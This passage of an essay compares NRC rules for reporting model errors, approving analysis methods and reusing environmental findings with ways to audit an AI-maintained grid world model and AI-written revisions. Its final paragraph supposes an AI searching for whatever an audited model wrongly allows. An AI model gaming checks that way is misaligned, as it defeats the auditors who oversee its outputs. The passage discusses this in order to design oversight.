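The regulation also requires the plant to estimate how much each change to the calculation model, or error in it, alters the highest calculated cladding temperature. The plant has to report each change or error, with its estimated effect, to the NRC at least once a year. If the temperature differs by more than 50°F (28°C), the change or error counts as significant, and the plant has to report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action to show that the plant still complies.

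Small errors also count towards the threshold, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 25°F, the total is 55°F and the plant has to act, although the net change is only 5°F. This is sensible because errors that offset each other in one accident may not do so in another.

A grid operator could adopt a similar rule. With a threshold of 10 MW, a correction that raised the worst-case flow by 6 MW and another that lowered it by 5 MW would together trigger a re-audit, because their sizes add up to 11 MW. A single correction of 2 MW would only go into the yearly report. The rule would supplement the regular re-audit interval and prevent trivial corrections from using up the budget.

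The rule can work only after someone has found an error. Major losses of cooling water are so rare that normal operation hardly tests the model. People therefore have to find most errors through experiments or by examining the calculations. The grid operator has an advantage because it can compare its model with reality every hour.

A petition summarised on FR Tracker, a website that follows US government notices, asked the NRC to replace the limits on cladding temperature and oxidation with a limit on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% for a small pipe break and 10% for a large one. PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025) reports that the NRC refused, so the existing criteria remained in force in July 2025. The NRC put forward a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, but it is still a proposal.

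### Revising an approved method

A sponsor that revises an approved report has to repeat the approval procedure, although a small change may qualify for a shorter track. Reviewing the revision can therefore take from three months to as long as the first review. The procedure sets no expiry date. When a report becomes obsolete, the sponsor can ask the NRC to withdraw it, after which plants can no longer cite it in licence applications.

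Plants also need permission to change many of the methods in their own safety analyses. Current rules let a plant alter part of a method without prior approval if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It can also switch to another method that the NRC has already approved for the same purpose. The exception for conservative results resembles letting the grid operator adopt more cautious edits before the auditors have examined them.

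*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's July 2026 proposal, argues that these rules can discourage plants from adopting better tools. A more accurate model may require a licence amendment simply because it differs from the old one. The seL4 developers faced a similar obstacle when they left a faster routine unverified.

### Approving the checking process instead

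The NRC proposes to approve a plant's process for testing models, so that staff wouldn't have to review every new model. The process would have three parts. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, validation compares the results with real measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be. A plant with an approved process could change a method without asking the NRC first, as long as the new method passed these tests. The NRC points to similar guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2023.

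The NRC doesn't think one programme could cover everything, because the physics, numerical techniques and uncertainties vary too much, so it would have to approve a process tailored to each evaluation method. The first approval would still be expensive, but later revisions could be much cheaper. The NRC expects new reactor designs to benefit most, because their operators could update the models as data came in. Power Magazine describes the whole 553-page proposal as possibly the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

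Approving a process would also shorten the queue of AI-written revisions waiting for the grid model's auditors, because the operator could adopt any revision that passed an approved set of tests. But no outsider would examine a revision before the operator adopted it, so revisions that relax the model should probably still need outside approval.

Reuse doesn't remove the need for experienced reviewers either. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes a rule that lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. The NRC will accept the data as evidence but still evaluate each commercial project independently. The article also reports that the NRC is losing staff unusually fast. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing that the people leaving were the most senior and that interns and fellows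 would replace them.

### Generic environmental findings

The NRC also reuses environmental findings. National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) explains that under a rule that took effect in May 2026, companies that want to build a reactor can cite general conclusions about the reactor's environmental effects. The NRC examined 119 issues and reached a reusable conclusion on 100. Another 17 need a separate analysis for every project, and the science on the remaining two was too uncertain.

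Each reusable finding comes with stated assumptions. For example, the finding on noise assumes that noise stays below 65 decibels. A company can rely on a finding if its project meets the assumptions and the company has identified no significant new information. Otherwise, the company has to analyse that issue itself.

The exception for new information is worth copying. A grid schedule might meet every written limit on the model's use even though an engineer had just learned that the line was corroding. Under a rule like the NRC's, that knowledge alone would bar the operator from relying on the certificate.

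The saving is probably smaller than the count of 100 issues suggests, because those are the issues on which the NRC expects small or beneficial effects. The 17 that need separate analysis may take much more work. A world model could have the same imbalance if its audited part covered routine conditions and left the difficult ones to be checked for each output.

### Differences from AI outputs

The NRC can have an expert check each use of an approved model because people write licence applications slowly and the United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors. If every hourly grid schedule needed a 40-hour check, the checks would take 350,400 hours a year, or about 200 full-time engineers. An AI system can reuse an approved model at its own pace only if machines check nearly all the conditions, so people have to write those conditions in a form that machines can test.

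The NRC's reviewers work in a field with decades of experiments and operating records. Even so, reviewing a complex report can take them two years, and the agency acknowledges that developers of advanced reactors often lack extensive experimental data when they first apply for a licence. Auditors of a model that relates DNA sequences to disease would have much less evidence to work with than auditors of a model of reactor cooling.

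A plant's engineers may look for a method that gives a favourable result, but they can submit only a few applications and must answer questions about each. The NRC's record of approving methods for human applicants therefore can't show how thorough an audit must be when an AI searches for whatever the model wrongly allows.
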